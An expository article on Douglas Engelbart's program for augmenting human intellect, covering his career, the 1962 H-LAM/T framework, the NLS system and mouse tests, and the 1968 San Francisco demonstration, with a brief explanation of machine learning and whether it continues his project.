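# Douglas Engelbart's program for augmenting human intellect, and whether machine learning continues it

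## Engelbart, the computers of his time, and the question machine learning raises

Douglas Engelbart (1925–2013) was an American electrical engineer who argued that computers could make people better at understanding and solving difficult problems. He set out his plan for this in a 1962 report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*. In December 1968, he and his laboratory at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organization in Menlo Park, California, demonstrated a working system at a conference in San Francisco. According to DARPA, the US defense research agency that helped fund it, the system was the first with a mouse, hypertext links and windows on the screen. Those inventions brought him most of his awards, but the Doug Engelbart Institute's *Historic Firsts* describes the main focus of his research as raising people's collective ability to deal with hard problems.

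Engelbart used "augmentation" to mean raising a person's or group's ability to understand complex situations and solve problems by redesigning the whole system of people, tools and methods. A new machine is only one part of such a redesign, since its users may also need new ways of writing, new working habits and a lot of practice.

The programs in Engelbart's laboratory consisted of instructions that people had written. The most capable software of the 2020s is built with machine learning, in which a program learns much of its behavior from examples. People disagree about whether such software continues Engelbart's project.

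### A goal for a career

Engelbart grew up on a small farmstead near Portland, Oregon, during the Depression. His father, who sold and repaired radios, died when Engelbart was nine. Rumors about radar, then a military secret, drew him to study electrical engineering at Oregon State College in 1942. After two years, the Navy drafted him and trained him to maintain radar sets. A radar set turned returning pulses into a picture on a cathode-ray screen, and an operator could turn a crank to move a marker across the picture. Engelbart told Lowood and Adams (1986), in the oral history *Douglas Engelbart*, that this training let him imagine a computer driving a screen before he knew how a computer worked.

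The Navy shipped Engelbart to the Philippines just as Japan surrendered. There, in a Red Cross library, he read an article by Vannevar Bush, who had coordinated American scientific research during the war. *As We May Think* (Bush, 1945) proposed the memex, a desk that would store a person's books, letters and notes on microfilm and project them onto screens. Its owner could permanently link any two items and string many items into a named trail, to follow again years later or copy for a friend.

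It is uncertain how much the article shaped Engelbart's career. Barnes (1997), in *Douglas Carl Engelbart*, credits it with inspiring him to work on tools for knowledge. Engelbart (1962) was more cautious in *Letter to Vannevar Bush and Program On Human Effectiveness*, where he asked Bush for permission to quote the article and wrote that it had "probably" influenced him. He added that when he came across it again, about three years before the letter, he was startled by how closely his own aims had followed it. In the five years after he first read it, he finished his degree and took an ordinary engineering job.

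That job was at the Ames laboratory in Mountain View, California, where the forerunner of NASA ran its wind tunnels. In December 1950, at twenty-five, Engelbart became engaged, and on the drive to work he realized that a steady job and a marriage were the last of his goals. He spent the next few months looking for a new one. He decided to do as much good for mankind as he could while earning enough to live on, and he considered campaigns he might join or start. Many seemed likely to backfire. He had read about people who rid a region of malaria, after which the population outgrew its food supply and the soil wore out. A campaign also had no product to sell, so it would struggle to raise money and recruit people.

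These doubts led Engelbart to a more general argument, which he retold in his 1986 memoir, *The Augmented Knowledge Workshop*. He argued that mankind's problems were growing more complex and that the more critical ones were growing more urgent. If complexity and urgency could be measured, their product would indicate how hard a problem was to deal with, and he believed that this difficulty was rising faster than people's ability to cope. He offered no units or data, so the formula is best read as a way of stating a worry. But it suggested a job to do, since raising people's general ability to cope would help with malaria and many other problems.

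Engelbart pictured what he, as an electrical engineer, could do about it. He saw himself at a large screen, working with text, diagrams and new kinds of symbols that a computer rearranged at his command, while colleagues at other screens worked with him through the same machine. Within weeks he had committed his career to this idea, though he had only read about computers and had never seen one. He told Lowood and Adams that a "computer" at Ames was an underpaid woman with a hand calculator, and that the laboratory had rooms full of them.

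Engelbart enrolled at the University of California, Berkeley, where a group under the engineer Paul Morton was building a digital computer, which it finished only after he had left. The first working machine he saw, around 1953, was in Los Angeles. He recalled in Eklund's *Interview with Douglas Engelbart* (1994) that it had a memory of some 250 words and ran for about fifteen minutes between failures. Engelbart wanted computers to manipulate symbols and help with reasoning, so he took philosophy courses in logic, which Morton thought a waste. In 1955 he settled for a doctorate on gas-filled tubes that could store a pattern of glowing spots and shift it along. According to *A Lifetime Pursuit*, a short biography by his daughter Christina Engelbart, a colleague then warned him that he would be an acting assistant professor forever if he kept talking about his "wild ideas". He moved to SRI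 in 1957, earned some standing there with patents on magnetic components, and by 1959 had a small Air Force grant to work on his own subject.

### Waiting for the machine

The indifference Engelbart met is easier to understand given what computers were used for at the time. Their first sponsors had wanted them for arithmetic. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017), an essay in the online journal *Distill*, recounts that the US Army commissioned the early electronic computer ENIAC to calculate artillery firing tables, and that other machines simulated nuclear explosions or forecast the weather.

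Around 1960, large computers usually ran programs in batches. A programmer punched a program onto cards and handed the deck to an operator, who ran it in turn with other people's jobs. The results came back hours or days later. The Computer History Museum's *IBM 7090 Data Processing System* gives that wait for one well-known machine of the period. If the printout showed a mistake, the programmer corrected the cards and joined the queue again.

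John McCarthy, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), put the wait for each run there at between 3 and 36 hours in *A Time Sharing Operator Program for our Projected IBM 709* (McCarthy, 1959). To find an error, a programmer had to see what the machine's storage locations held when the program stopped. Perhaps 20 locations out of 1,000 mattered, but the programmer couldn't list them in advance, because the contents of each one helped show where to look next. Requesting them one run at a time would have taken at least 60 hours, so programmers had the machine print all 1,000 and left most of the printout unread.

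The system made sense as long as the machine's time was worth more than the programmer's. A person at a console spends much of a session reading and thinking while an expensive computer stands idle. Corbató, Daggett and Daley (1962), in *An Experimental Time-Sharing System*, called debugging directly at the machine "grossly wasteful of computer time." Their remedy, which McCarthy had also urged, was time-sharing, in which the computer works on one user's program for a short burst, then on the next user's, and returns to each within about a fifth of a second, roughly a human reaction time. If *n* people make requests at once, each gets on average 1/*n* of the machine's speed, which is enough for someone who is mostly thinking. The experimental system at MIT served three people at typewriters while a conventional job ran in the background. Corbató and colleagues reported that once users had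 grown accustomed to quick responses, they found a delay of even a fraction of a minute exasperating.

A few people already had computers that responded at once. SAGE, the air defense network that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed for the US Air Force, gave its operators consoles showing the aircraft in their sector. The operators used a light gun to assign each aircraft an identification number, according to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*. But SAGE had a single urgent purpose, and the time-sharing researchers wanted speed chiefly so that people could get programs working.

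Engelbart wanted to use a computer to draft a document or rearrange an argument, which many of his colleagues thought was absurd. He confirmed to Eklund a story that the man who started computer science at Stanford would not have known what to do with a response that came in under twenty minutes. Others laughed at using a whole computer for editing. They had a point, because the only suitable small commercial machine that Engelbart knew of in 1963 cost well over $100,000 and had about 12 kilobytes of memory. One government agency turned him down on the grounds that Palo Alto was so far from the centers of computing expertise that he would never find the staff. His project got its main start in 1963 with money from ARPA (now DARPA), where the new head of computing research was J. C. R. Licklider, who had written about "man-computer symbiosis."

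### Rules that nobody wrote

Artificial intelligence (AI), McCarthy's field, is the effort to build machines that perform tasks for which people need intelligence. One way to do this is to work out the rules for a task and write them into a program. Machine learning is the branch of AI that instead obtains the program's behavior from examples.

Suppose an office wants to separate complaints from the rest of its mail. A programmer could write a rule that puts any letter containing the word "refund" or "broken" in the complaints pile. The rule wrongly catches "my broken leg has healed, thank you" and misses "I have now waited six weeks." But anyone can read it, see why a letter landed in the wrong pile, and change it.

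Alternatively, the office could take 10,000 letters that its clerks have already sorted and train a classifier on them. The classifier is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights are arbitrary at first, so the sorting is too. A training program puts a letter through the formula, compares the output with the clerk's decision, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many rounds, the classifier sorts even new letters well. The programmers chose the general form of the formula and the procedure for adjusting it, but they never wrote down what makes a letter a complaint. Whatever the classifier has learned about that is stored in the final values of the weights.

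If the formula had one weight for each word, a person could read the list and see that "refund" counts heavily. A neural network, the type of model behind most current AI, is harder to read. It passes its input through layers of small units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the total (replacing a negative total with zero, for instance), and sends the result to the next layer. Partway through, the letter has become a list of numbers, which training shaped to help with the sorting. This list is a learned representation, an internal numerical description of the data that no person designed. One number might track an impatient tone, and another some mixture of features for which there is no word.

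Learned representations can capture expertise. The network in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* was trained on more than 50,000 fonts. When a user makes its capital "A" bolder, the crossbar moves down, which keeps the enclosed space above it from filling in. Professional designers often do the same to make the letter easier to read. The network learned this habit from the examples, whereas capturing all such habits in a conventional program would take immense work.

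An opaque model is one whose behavior people can observe but whose internal workings they do not readily understand. The term does not imply secrecy. The developers of a neural network can print out every weight, much as McCarthy's programmers could print out a machine's entire storage, and still learn little about how the network works.

A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, is a very large neural network that developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. They usually train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. An AI agent is a system that takes a goal, chooses a step toward it, carries out the step with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and uses the result to choose the next step. Agents are now commonly built around a language model. Delegation means giving an AI system a goal and letting it choose and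 carry out the steps.

In the outline of his program that he sent to Bush, Engelbart wrote that "a computer can manipulate any symbol in any describable way." In his own tools, a designer first decided what following a link or moving a paragraph should do, and programmers then wrote the code. Users could learn the operation, rely on it, and ask for a better one. A machine learning model manipulates symbols in ways that nobody described beforehand and that its developers may be unable to describe afterward. This difference raises the question of whether machine learning continues Engelbart's project.

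Writers disagree about whether machine learning continues Engelbart's program, and his own early dealings with AI do not settle the question. The outline named AI research as perhaps the most useful guide for the program's early work, yet Engelbart also remembered hoping for common ground with the field and finding that his ideas came out "remarkably pallid" once other specialists had restated them in their own terms. Some writers hold that machine learning belongs to a rival project, which aims to have machines take over intellectual tasks rather than to make people more capable. Others see learned models as a source of new tools for thought, because a suitable interface could let people work with the representations inside them. A third view is that delegation is itself a form of augmentation, since a person who directs capable agents can solve problems they could not solve alone.

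## The 1962 framework

*Augmenting Human Intellect* grew out of a study that SRI and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research paid for. In 1962, Engelbart offered a framework for thinking about how people solve problems, a fictional demonstration of what a computer might add, and a plan for research. He did not yet have a working system to describe. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'* compares the framework's lasting relevance to that of Einstein's theory of relativity. Engelbart (1963) was more cautious in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, calling the framework tentative and warning readers not to take it as "a collection of factual statements."

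Engelbart listed six gains that count as augmentation. A person might understand a situation faster or better, or reach a useful understanding of one that had been too complex. They might also find solutions faster, find better ones, or solve problems that had seemed insoluble. He had in mind the problems that diplomats, executives, scientists, lawyers, designers and other professionals face, whether those problems last twenty minutes or twenty years.

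Half of the gains on this list concern comprehension. An executive who gets a correct answer sooner has gained a speedier solution but may understand the situation no better. Engelbart wrote that augmentation meant "a mixture" of the gains and did not say whether solutions alone would be enough.

His opening illustration combines the two. An architect sits at a screen three feet across, designing a building for a steep hillside. He decides what to look at next, and the computer does the calculating and drawing. When he points to two spots on the site, the screen shows the distance and the difference in height between them. When he specifies a six-inch floor slab and twelve-inch walls, the structure appears. The computer works out that one window will reflect the sun onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Later the architect traces the future occupants' daily routines to find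 where they will get in each other's way. He stores the design with his working lists so that a client or another architect can explore his reasoning and add notes.

### The person as part of a system

Engelbart argued that people cannot tackle complex problems with their senses, muscles and native mental abilities alone, so every competent professional is already augmented by four kinds of aid that their culture has developed. Artifacts are physical objects, including tools for handling symbols, such as pencils and computers. Language is the set of concepts into which a person divides the world, along with the symbols for those concepts. Methodology is the set of procedures and strategies a person uses to organize work toward a goal. Training makes a person skilled enough with the other three to use them effectively.

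Engelbart's unit of analysis was what he called the H-LAM/T system, a Human using Language, Artifacts and Methodology, in which he is Trained. Someone who grew up without cars may have the same eyes, hands and brain as a city driver but cannot drive through traffic. A training program can gradually teach them to do so. Engelbart believed that people always learn and act in small steps, and that language, artifacts, methodology and training break a large problem into steps a person can manage.

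Engelbart pictured the steps of a task in layers. Muscle movements make up a pencil stroke, strokes make up a letter, and writing is one of the processes used in organizing a committee. Each person has a repertoire of such processes and recombines them for new tasks. This layered set of human and mechanical processes is the capability hierarchy, which Engelbart often called the "repertoire hierarchy."

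To find the bottom of the hierarchy, a designer would ask whether some change could usefully improve a capability and, if so, break it down further. Whether a capability can be improved depends on which changes the designer will consider. Engelbart noted that one project might rule out extensive retraining or undignified behavior, while another might accept years of training, very expensive equipment or special drugs.

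Engelbart's main example is writing a memo. The writer plans it, develops the subject matter, composes the text, produces a paper copy and distributes it. A writer can plan, develop and compose a one-paragraph memo mentally. Engelbart calls processes that take place entirely within a person explicit-human processes. Producing and distributing the copy are composite processes because they combine human actions with the workings of artifacts. For a complicated memo, all five steps are composite, since the writer needs at least a pencil and paper to plan it and may go through several drafts. The word "memorandum" and the idea of a formal package of information that goes to a particular set of people are part of the system's language.

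An explicit-artifact process is one that an artifact carries out without human intervention. When a typist presses a key, the finger's movement is explicit-human and the movement of the linkage inside the typewriter is explicit-artifact. The interface is the boundary where the two processes connect. The interface also supplies concepts and operations to think with. For example, a writer whose machine can move a paragraph begins to think of paragraphs as movable. Engineers had used the term "man-machine interface" for some years, but Engelbart pointed out that people had had interfaces with their artifacts for centuries.

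The person writing the memo also has to decide when to stop planning and start writing. Engelbart called the ability to make such decisions the executive capability and located all of the system's methodology in it. It draws on learned methods, rules of thumb, habit, intuition and prejudice. He compared the hierarchy to a network of contractors who each plan a job, then hire and supervise subcontractors, down to the people who do the actual work. In the H-LAM/T system, one person does the planning and record keeping for the entire network, usually with no training in most of those roles. Hard problems make this more difficult, because the plan changes as the person's understanding grows, and each change means revising the records at every level. People often keep a poor plan because changing it takes too much effort.

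Engelbart expected significant gains even from a computer that only made this supervision more efficient. He hoped it would give people "the freedom and power of disorderly processes." But he thought the computer could also take the executive role. In the fictional demonstration, a researcher named Joe starts a procedure for naming and defining a new category. The computer then chooses the questions and Joe answers them. After a little over a minute, it displays two possible names and a definition. Joe remarks that the computer is now "in the executive seat." Joe chose the procedure, though, and can take the definition apart and check it.

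### How one change spreads

Because capabilities depend on one another, improving one can alter many others. To illustrate this, Engelbart asked readers to imagine a fast electric typewriter that adds an invisible code to each character it prints. When the user sweeps a pencil-shaped reader across a line of old text, the machine types the same words again. A memory in the machine lets the user sweep faster than it can type.

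The machine directly improves only one low-level capability, composing and modifying text, but the effects spread up the hierarchy. Its owner could write down thoughts in any order and quickly compile a rearranged draft. Updating written records would be so easy that the owner could keep special files and draw on them in all current work. Those files would make more complicated working procedures practical.

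A change can also spread down, when a new high-level procedure gives people a use for a low-level ability they had neglected. Engelbart gave no example of this, but the reuse of old passages in writing could serve as one. A writer who does this regularly has a reason to type a short label above each passage. Anyone with an ordinary typewriter could have typed such labels, but without regular reuse they would have been a waste of time.

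Office workers later got machines that made rearranging text easy, and the way they wrote offers a modest check on the prediction. Whiteside, Archer and colleagues (1982) recorded every keystroke that six people made while writing their own reports and memos with an experimental screen editor. Of the 510,503 keystrokes made in 86 hours of active work, more than half were ordinary typing, about a third moved the cursor, and only about 300 were presses of the keys for moving or copying text. One press can move a whole passage, so the count understates how useful those keys were. Still, the workers do not seem to have composed mainly by rearranging old drafts. In Engelbart's terms, they may have kept their old methodology despite having at least three weeks' experience with the new artifact.

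Engelbart expected this sort of delay if the market was left to itself. Sellers would introduce equipment slowly, and buyers for more radical machines would appear only after people had gradually changed their habits. He wanted researchers to speed this up by redesigning tools and working methods together.

### Where the intelligence is

Engelbart asked which part of a system becomes more intelligent when better tools let a person solve harder problems. He approached the question by analyzing a computer doing a complex job. A programmer can break the job down into statements in a programming language, the statements into smaller functions, and the functions into basic machine commands. Engineers can continue down through storage units and adders to logic circuits and transistors, below which is physics. No one finds a component at any level that contains the intelligence.

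Engelbart concluded that intelligence is spread throughout the hierarchy and depends on organization. He borrowed the biologists' term "synergism," which describes parts cooperating to produce a total effect greater than the sum of their separate effects. He called synergism "our most likely candidate" for the source of intelligence and had no doubt that human intelligence arises from nerve cells in this way.

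The term "synergism" names the effect more than it explains it. A working computer can do things that a heap of its parts cannot, so organization matters, but the term does not help a designer choose between two ways of organizing the parts. Engelbart acknowledged a version of this problem when he wrote that no existing theory was adequate for evaluating the whole system, and that improving it would therefore take experiments.

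During the study, people joked that Engelbart was looking for an "intelligence amplifier," a term he credited to the cybernetics researcher W. Ross Ashby. He rejected the term at first because he was not trying to make anyone's brain more intelligent. He later accepted it, on the view that the amplified intelligence belongs to the H-LAM/T system as a whole. For example, someone may be able to multiply two six-digit numbers on paper but not mentally, though their brain is the same in both cases. By this standard, he remarked, people had been developing "artificial intelligence" for centuries.

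Engelbart doubted that native intelligence was the limit on most people's effectiveness. He thought redesigning the system could bring gains comparable to those in personal travel since the days of horses and sailboats. This was a hope, and he had no measurements to support it.

Placing the intelligence in the system leaves the person's part unclear. If the system solves more problems, its intelligence has grown, whether the person or the machine did the work. On a strict reading, a sufficiently good machine would amplify someone's intelligence even if all they did was press its only button. But elsewhere in the report, Engelbart assumed that the key decision in solving a complex problem comes from the state of the person's mind, and that the basic purpose of everything the system does beforehand is to bring the mind to that state. On this assumption, the person has to understand the problem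 before the system can solve it.

### Symbols outside the head

Engelbart thought computers could help people reach that understanding because so much human thinking relies on symbols. He divided the history of thought into four stages.

1. **Concept manipulation.** People think without words. Someone who lets a door swing shut suddenly pictures the person behind them, who is carrying hot coffee and sticky pastries, and reaches back to stop it.
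2. **Symbol manipulation.** People let a mental symbol stand for a concept. A shepherd who can count has to remember only the number twenty-seven, not what each of the twenty-seven sheep looks like.
3. **Manual, external symbol manipulation.** People make marks in sand or on paper, which supplement their memory and their ability to visualize.
4. **Automated external symbol manipulation.** A computer arranges, stores, recalls and transforms the symbols in front of a person, very quickly and with little effort on the person's part.

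Engelbart wanted to bring about the fourth stage. He expected it to involve concepts nobody had yet imagined, just as people without writing could not have predicted the bar graph or long division.

This expectation rests on Engelbart's "Neo-Whorfian" hypothesis. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf had argued that the structure of a culture's language limits its view of the world. Engelbart added that a culture's language and its capability for effective intellectual activity both depend, as they evolve, on "the means by which individuals control the external manipulation of symbols." If so, tools such as pencils and computers influence thought both directly and by changing language.

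Engelbart himself raised the objection that language may simply adapt to thought, since people who often need a concept that is hard to express will find an easier way to express it. He replied that English had changed much less since Shakespeare than daily life had, and was therefore unlikely to be the best possible language for solving problems. But English could fall short of the best and still be adequate, and his reply doesn't show that writing tools have much to do with its shortcomings.

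To explore the hypothesis, Engelbart looked for a simple way to improve how people handle symbols, but found it easier to make the task harder. He fastened a pencil to a brick and compared writing with it to typing and ordinary pencil writing. The brick pencil was slower and less precise. Writing quickly with it required larger letters, and writing the passage twice tired an untrained arm. He then imagined a civilization that had never had a better writing tool. Its record keeping, and so its commerce and government, would have developed differently. The effort of writing out long calculations and arguments would have discouraged many people from attempting them, and its symbols would probably have taken fewer movements to write.

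The brick-pencil trial showed that a heavy pencil makes writing slow and tiring, but any broader conclusion is conjecture. The hypothesis is about how cultures develop over generations, and writing out a passage or two can't test that. The trial also left out training, one of Engelbart's four means of augmentation. People who had used brick pencils since childhood would have had stronger arms and better techniques. Evidence that a worse tool does harm is also weak evidence that a better one would help, because losing ordinary pencils could severely hinder written thought even if a tool twice as good added very little. Engelbart found only slight "intuitive substantiation" in the exercise, and he assumed the hypothesis was true "for the sake of discussion."

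To explore one possible improvement, Engelbart imagined that almost everyone carried a cheap device that could hold as much as an unabridged dictionary and display any definition in under three seconds. He asked how vocabulary, schools and organizations would change, but did not try to answer.

### Five kinds of structuring

To explain how better handling of symbols would lead to better thinking, Engelbart distinguished five kinds of "structuring," or organizing parts so that they achieve more together than separately.

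Mental structuring is the organization of images, associations and concepts in a person's mind that enables them to understand, judge and act. Engelbart said he did not know how it comes about. It might grow like a garden, develop through practice like a basketball team, or be assembled piece by piece like a machine. He thought research could proceed without an answer, by finding out which experiences improve people's understanding.

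Concept structuring is the arrangement of ideas that a person can work out consciously and explain to others. A basic hypothesis of the study was that people could deliberately design better concept structures, which learners would find easier to turn into understanding. Symbol structuring is the way words, numerals, lists or diagrams represent those ideas. Numbers, for example, are generally easier to grasp in Arabic numerals than in Roman ones.

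A computer could also show the same material in a new way on request, using an internal record that the user need never see. It might gather every statement relevant to one point in an argument, or replace a specialist's terms with the reader's own definitions.

Process structuring means organizing actions, from the finger movements of typing to the plan of a working day. Physical structuring means building the artifacts. These categories largely match the four augmentation means. Concept and symbol structuring make up language, process structuring covers methodology, and physical structuring covers artifacts.

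If the equipment stays the same, the other four kinds form a feedback loop. Suppose a researcher learns a faster way to rearrange notes on a screen, an improvement in process structuring. The researcher can now produce clearer outlines and diagrams, which help in forming better concepts and understanding the problem. That understanding lets the researcher devise a more powerful way of working with diagrams that would have been too complicated to organize or carry out before. Engelbart complained that most people imagined only a "one-pass improvement" from computers. He expected much more from going around the loop repeatedly.

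The gains from the loop could also shrink quickly. If the first pass makes someone 10 percent more effective and each later pass adds half as much as the one before, the total gain levels off at 20 percent. The total can grow without limit only if the gains shrink more slowly. Engelbart was confident of a "tremendous" gain, but he showed only that a loop exists, and how much it yields has to be found by experiment.

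### Starting with programmers

Engelbart presented the framework as a hypothesis to test. The results and figures in his demonstration are fictional, including the claims that lawyers, biologists and others acquire impressive abilities after fifteen hours of training and that teams gain even more than individuals.

Engelbart recommended augmenting computer programmers first, and gave nine reasons. Programmers can solve many realistic problems alone and without much reference material, which keeps experiments simple. Their programs follow exact rules of grammar and meaning, so a computer can help with them more easily than with ordinary prose. Asking "Does it actually work?" also makes their work easier to judge than most complex designs.

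The last reason became central to the plan. Augmentation research needs a lot of programming, so any method that helped programmers would also speed up the research. Engelbart wrote of a group "lifting itself by the bootstraps." In this strategy, known as bootstrapping, a research group uses the tools it builds to become better at building tools. It can do this because its members are among the people they are trying to help, those who work on complex intellectual problems.

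Engelbart proposed "turning loose" four to six people, or several groups of that size, to augment their own programming. They would start by composing and modifying simple arrangements of symbols and work up the hierarchy, developing whatever programming skills their research required. They might, for instance, write programs that answered questions about other programs, and add notes to their code that did nothing when it ran but helped the computer find things in it. He wanted "a quick and rough scaffolding" rather than a carefully engineered structure, because the group might discard its early ideas as it learned more.

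Engelbart planned to divide the work if the hypothesis held up. One team would keep improving the researchers' own tools, and another would build practical systems for people outside the group. He named the first general-purpose system CAUG-I, pronounced "cog-one." It would include a basic kit for organizing arguments, plans and files, and a toolmaker's kit for adapting the basic kit to the user's field and habits.

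### The experiments he dropped

This plan replaced a more scientific one. MouseSite's *Engelbart Papers*, an annotated list of documents from a Stanford archive, describes a June 1961 plan in which some researchers would invent new ways of working, others would develop ways to measure them, and a special laboratory would be used to test the inventions on people. That December, in *Program On Human Effectiveness*, Engelbart (1961) still intended to measure how test subjects performed on selected tasks with different sets of computer services and methods. He wanted eight to ten professionals, including psychologists, and test facilities worth $300,000 to $500,000.

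Ten months later, Engelbart wrote that he no longer recommended starting with controlled experiments on specially trained subjects. He kept only as much formal method as the researchers needed to recognize an improvement and compare competing innovations. He expected progress to be obvious, because the group would write working programs faster and find faults in existing ones sooner. If no gains were obvious after a year or so, it would be time to bring in more science.

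The change made sense because, in a fast-moving project, a feature might be obsolete before anyone finished studying it carefully. People also need time to develop new working methods, so an early experiment might measure little more than how unfamiliar the equipment was.

But Engelbart gave up the ability to tell what caused any improvement. The group would be practicing constantly, working on a project its members believed in, and using new tools at the same time. If they became faster, nobody could tell how much the tools had contributed without comparing them with similar programmers who had ordinary tools and just as much practice. People who build a tool are also unusual users of it, since they understand how it works and chose its features to suit themselves. And a working program is poor evidence that its author has become better at understanding complex situations, which was half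 of what Engelbart meant by augmentation.

His rule about waiting a year also had a weakness. It called for more science only if the group saw no gains, so a group that wrongly believed it was improving would have no reason to check.

Researchers outside Engelbart's group eventually ran controlled tests of part of NLS, the system his laboratory developed in the 1960s. Whiteside and colleagues summarize a study in which Roberts compared the NLS text editor with TECO, Wylbur, and a Wang word processor. Experts completed set editing tasks significantly faster with NLS and the Wang than with TECO and Wylbur. TECO was also significantly harder to learn than the other three.

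*The evaluation of text editors* describes a method of this kind and applies it to nine editors. The method measures how long experts take to do basic tasks, how much time they lose to errors and how quickly beginners learn, and it assesses which more complex tasks each editor can handle. NLS did well in Roberts's comparison, but editing text is near the bottom of the capability hierarchy, and a fast editor may or may not help its users understand a hard problem.

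## The oN-Line System and the 1968 demonstration

Engelbart's laboratory tested the 1962 framework on its own staff. The oN-Line System (NLS) was a set of programs for writing, rearranging, finding and studying text on a screen, with some support for drawings. By 1968 it ran on an SDS 940, a time-sharing computer with about 200 kilobytes of main memory. Engelbart and his lead engineer, William English, wanted the group to do all of its work on NLS, from scratch notes and memos to programs and final reports. Engelbart and English noted in *A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect* (1968) that this made the researchers the subjects of their own experiment, as the bootstrapping plan required.

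### Text as an outline

Engelbart and English thought of a person's concepts as a network, whereas print puts everything in a single sequence. To make more of the structure visible, they divided every file into "statements" and arranged these as an outline. A statement could be a heading, a paragraph or a line of a program, and its number showed its place in the outline. Statement 3E4 was the fourth item under 3E, which was the fifth item under 3.

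An outline gives each statement only one place, though an idea may be related to several others. Users recorded the other relationships as links, which could refer to a statement by number or by name. If someone inserted a new statement ahead of 3E4, the old 3E4 became 3E5, and links to 3E4 led to the wrong text. A statement kept its name wherever it moved. Links could also lead to other files and specify how to display the text.

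The part of a file on the screen was called a view, and three settings controlled what it contained. The level setting hid everything below a chosen depth in the outline. The truncation setting cut each statement to its first few lines. The content filter showed only statements that matched a pattern, such as "memory" within four words of "allocation." A reader who asked for the top two levels and one line per statement got something like a table of contents, and could then open a single section in full. Engelbart and English wrote that a skilled user might change the level and truncation settings several times in as many seconds. The reader could also freeze some statements at the top of the screen while moving through the rest below them.

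This was the kind of symbol structuring Engelbart had described in 1962. He and English reported that readers almost always disliked the numbered format at first but came to prefer it to ordinary print. They gave no figures, and their evidence came from a group that wrote all its documents this way.

### Giving commands

Most commands combined one of five operations (delete, insert, replace, move and copy) with one of nine types of text, including a character, a word, a statement, and a "branch," which was a statement with everything beneath it. A user who learned these 14 terms could form up to 45 commands.

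To delete a word, the user typed D and then W, and the words "Delete Word" appeared at the top of the screen. The cursor turned into an arrow to show that it was time to point. The user moved the arrow to any character in the word and pressed a button on the mouse. The computer underlined the word it was about to delete, and the user then pressed a "command accept" key.

One hand usually stayed on the mouse, so the laboratory gave the other a keyset with five keys like those of a piano. Pressing them singly or together produced 31 chords (2⁵ − 1). The keys stood for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and users typed a letter by pressing the keys that added up to its place in the alphabet. W, the twenty-third letter, took four keys (16 + 4 + 2 + 1). Engelbart and English found that about five hours of practice made the keyset worth using. It was slower than a typewriter keyboard, and users generally switched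 to the keyboard for anything longer than about ten characters.

Engelbart showed the conference audience how the features worked together by editing a shopping list. In the transcript, *1968 Demo* (Engelbart, 1968), he began with a flat list of more than twenty numbered items. He moved the carrots after the bananas and the aspirin after the paper towels. Keeping the items in order this way would soon have become difficult, so he added a new statement, "produce." After a false start, he moved the carrots and then the bananas to the level beneath it, followed by the oranges and apples as a group. NLS could then display the items' new numbers. He then hid the lower level, leaving only the main entries, and opened "produce" by itself.

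Next he brought up a longer version of the list, arranged by the stops he had to make on the way home. He jumped to the carrots by giving their number, 2A4. Later he swapped the produce with the canned goods, and NLS renumbered both. He also had a simple map of his route, on which each stop was a link. When he pointed to the library, the screen showed what he had to do there, including returning overdue books.

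Engelbart regrouped the items on his shopping list with a few commands. On paper, he would have had to copy out the list again for each new grouping. This showed that the easy rearrangement he had predicted in 1962 was possible, though a shopping list was far from the kind of problem that had led him to want it.

### Testing the mouse

Users pointed at text constantly, and in the mid-1960s the laboratory ran a controlled comparison of pointing devices, including the mouse, which it had developed itself. Two wheels at right angles on the underside of the mouse turned as the user pushed it across a table. One controlled the cursor's vertical movement and the other its horizontal movement. The tracking was imprecise, but users watched the cursor and corrected for any error. Engelbart (1973) recalled that some people with a faulty mouse had to move it in an arc to make the cursor follow a straight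 line, and did so without noticing.

The competing devices included a light pen, which the user held up to the screen, a Grafacon tablet, and two joysticks. One joystick controlled the cursor's position and the other controlled its speed. The group also built a lever that the user moved with a knee, which left both hands free for typing. A computer ran the tests and measured how quickly and accurately people selected targets under several conditions. It also measured how long they took to switch from pointing with one hand to typing with both.

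The results depended on the user's experience. According to the laboratory's report, quoted on the website Web Development History, the more experienced subjects were faster and more accurate with the mouse than with any other device. Inexperienced subjects did better with the light pen and the knee control. When Engelbart and English summarized the tests in 1968, they wrote that the mouse had proved better than a light pen or a joystick, but left out the inexperienced subjects' results. The omission is consistent with Engelbart's belief that professionals would accept a lot of training in return for more powerful tools, but it made the mouse's advantage look more general than it was.

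In *Display-Selection Techniques for Text Manipulation*, English, Engelbart and Berman (1967) concluded that the choice between devices such as the mouse and the light pen depended less on inherent differences in speed and accuracy than on what else the hand had to do and how easily it could reach the device. Engelbart later explained that the mouse stayed where the user left it, was easy to find again, and let the user change posture during a long session. The light pen was tiring, and users had to keep picking it up and putting it down.

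In a later study of pointing devices, Card, English and Burr (1978) noted that the 1967 experiment had not examined how the distance to the target affected the results, and had reported average times without saying how much they varied. Readers therefore could not judge how much a difference in averages meant. An advantage of a tenth of a second, for example, would mean very little if subjects differed from one another by half a second.

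Engelbart estimated that selecting something on the screen with the mouse took as much input as three to six keystrokes, which was often more than the task required. In 1973 he thought a skilled typist who selected text from the keyboard alone might be faster and more accurate than someone using a mouse and keyset.

### The presentation in San Francisco

The group presented NLS publicly at the Fall Joint Computer Conference in San Francisco. *Doug's 1968 Demo* (Engelbart and English, 1968) reproduces the film's title slide, which gives the date as December 8. That date is almost certainly wrong. The published paper gives December 9, and NASA's catalog entry for *A research center for augmenting human intellect* lists the conference as running from December 9 to 11. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *Doug's Great Demo* places the session on a Monday afternoon, and December 8 was a Sunday.

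Engelbart wore a headset and sat on stage at a console that the furniture company Herman Miller had helped design. The computer was 30 miles away in Menlo Park. A projector on loan from Ames, where he had once worked, showed his display on a screen 22 feet wide and 18 feet high.

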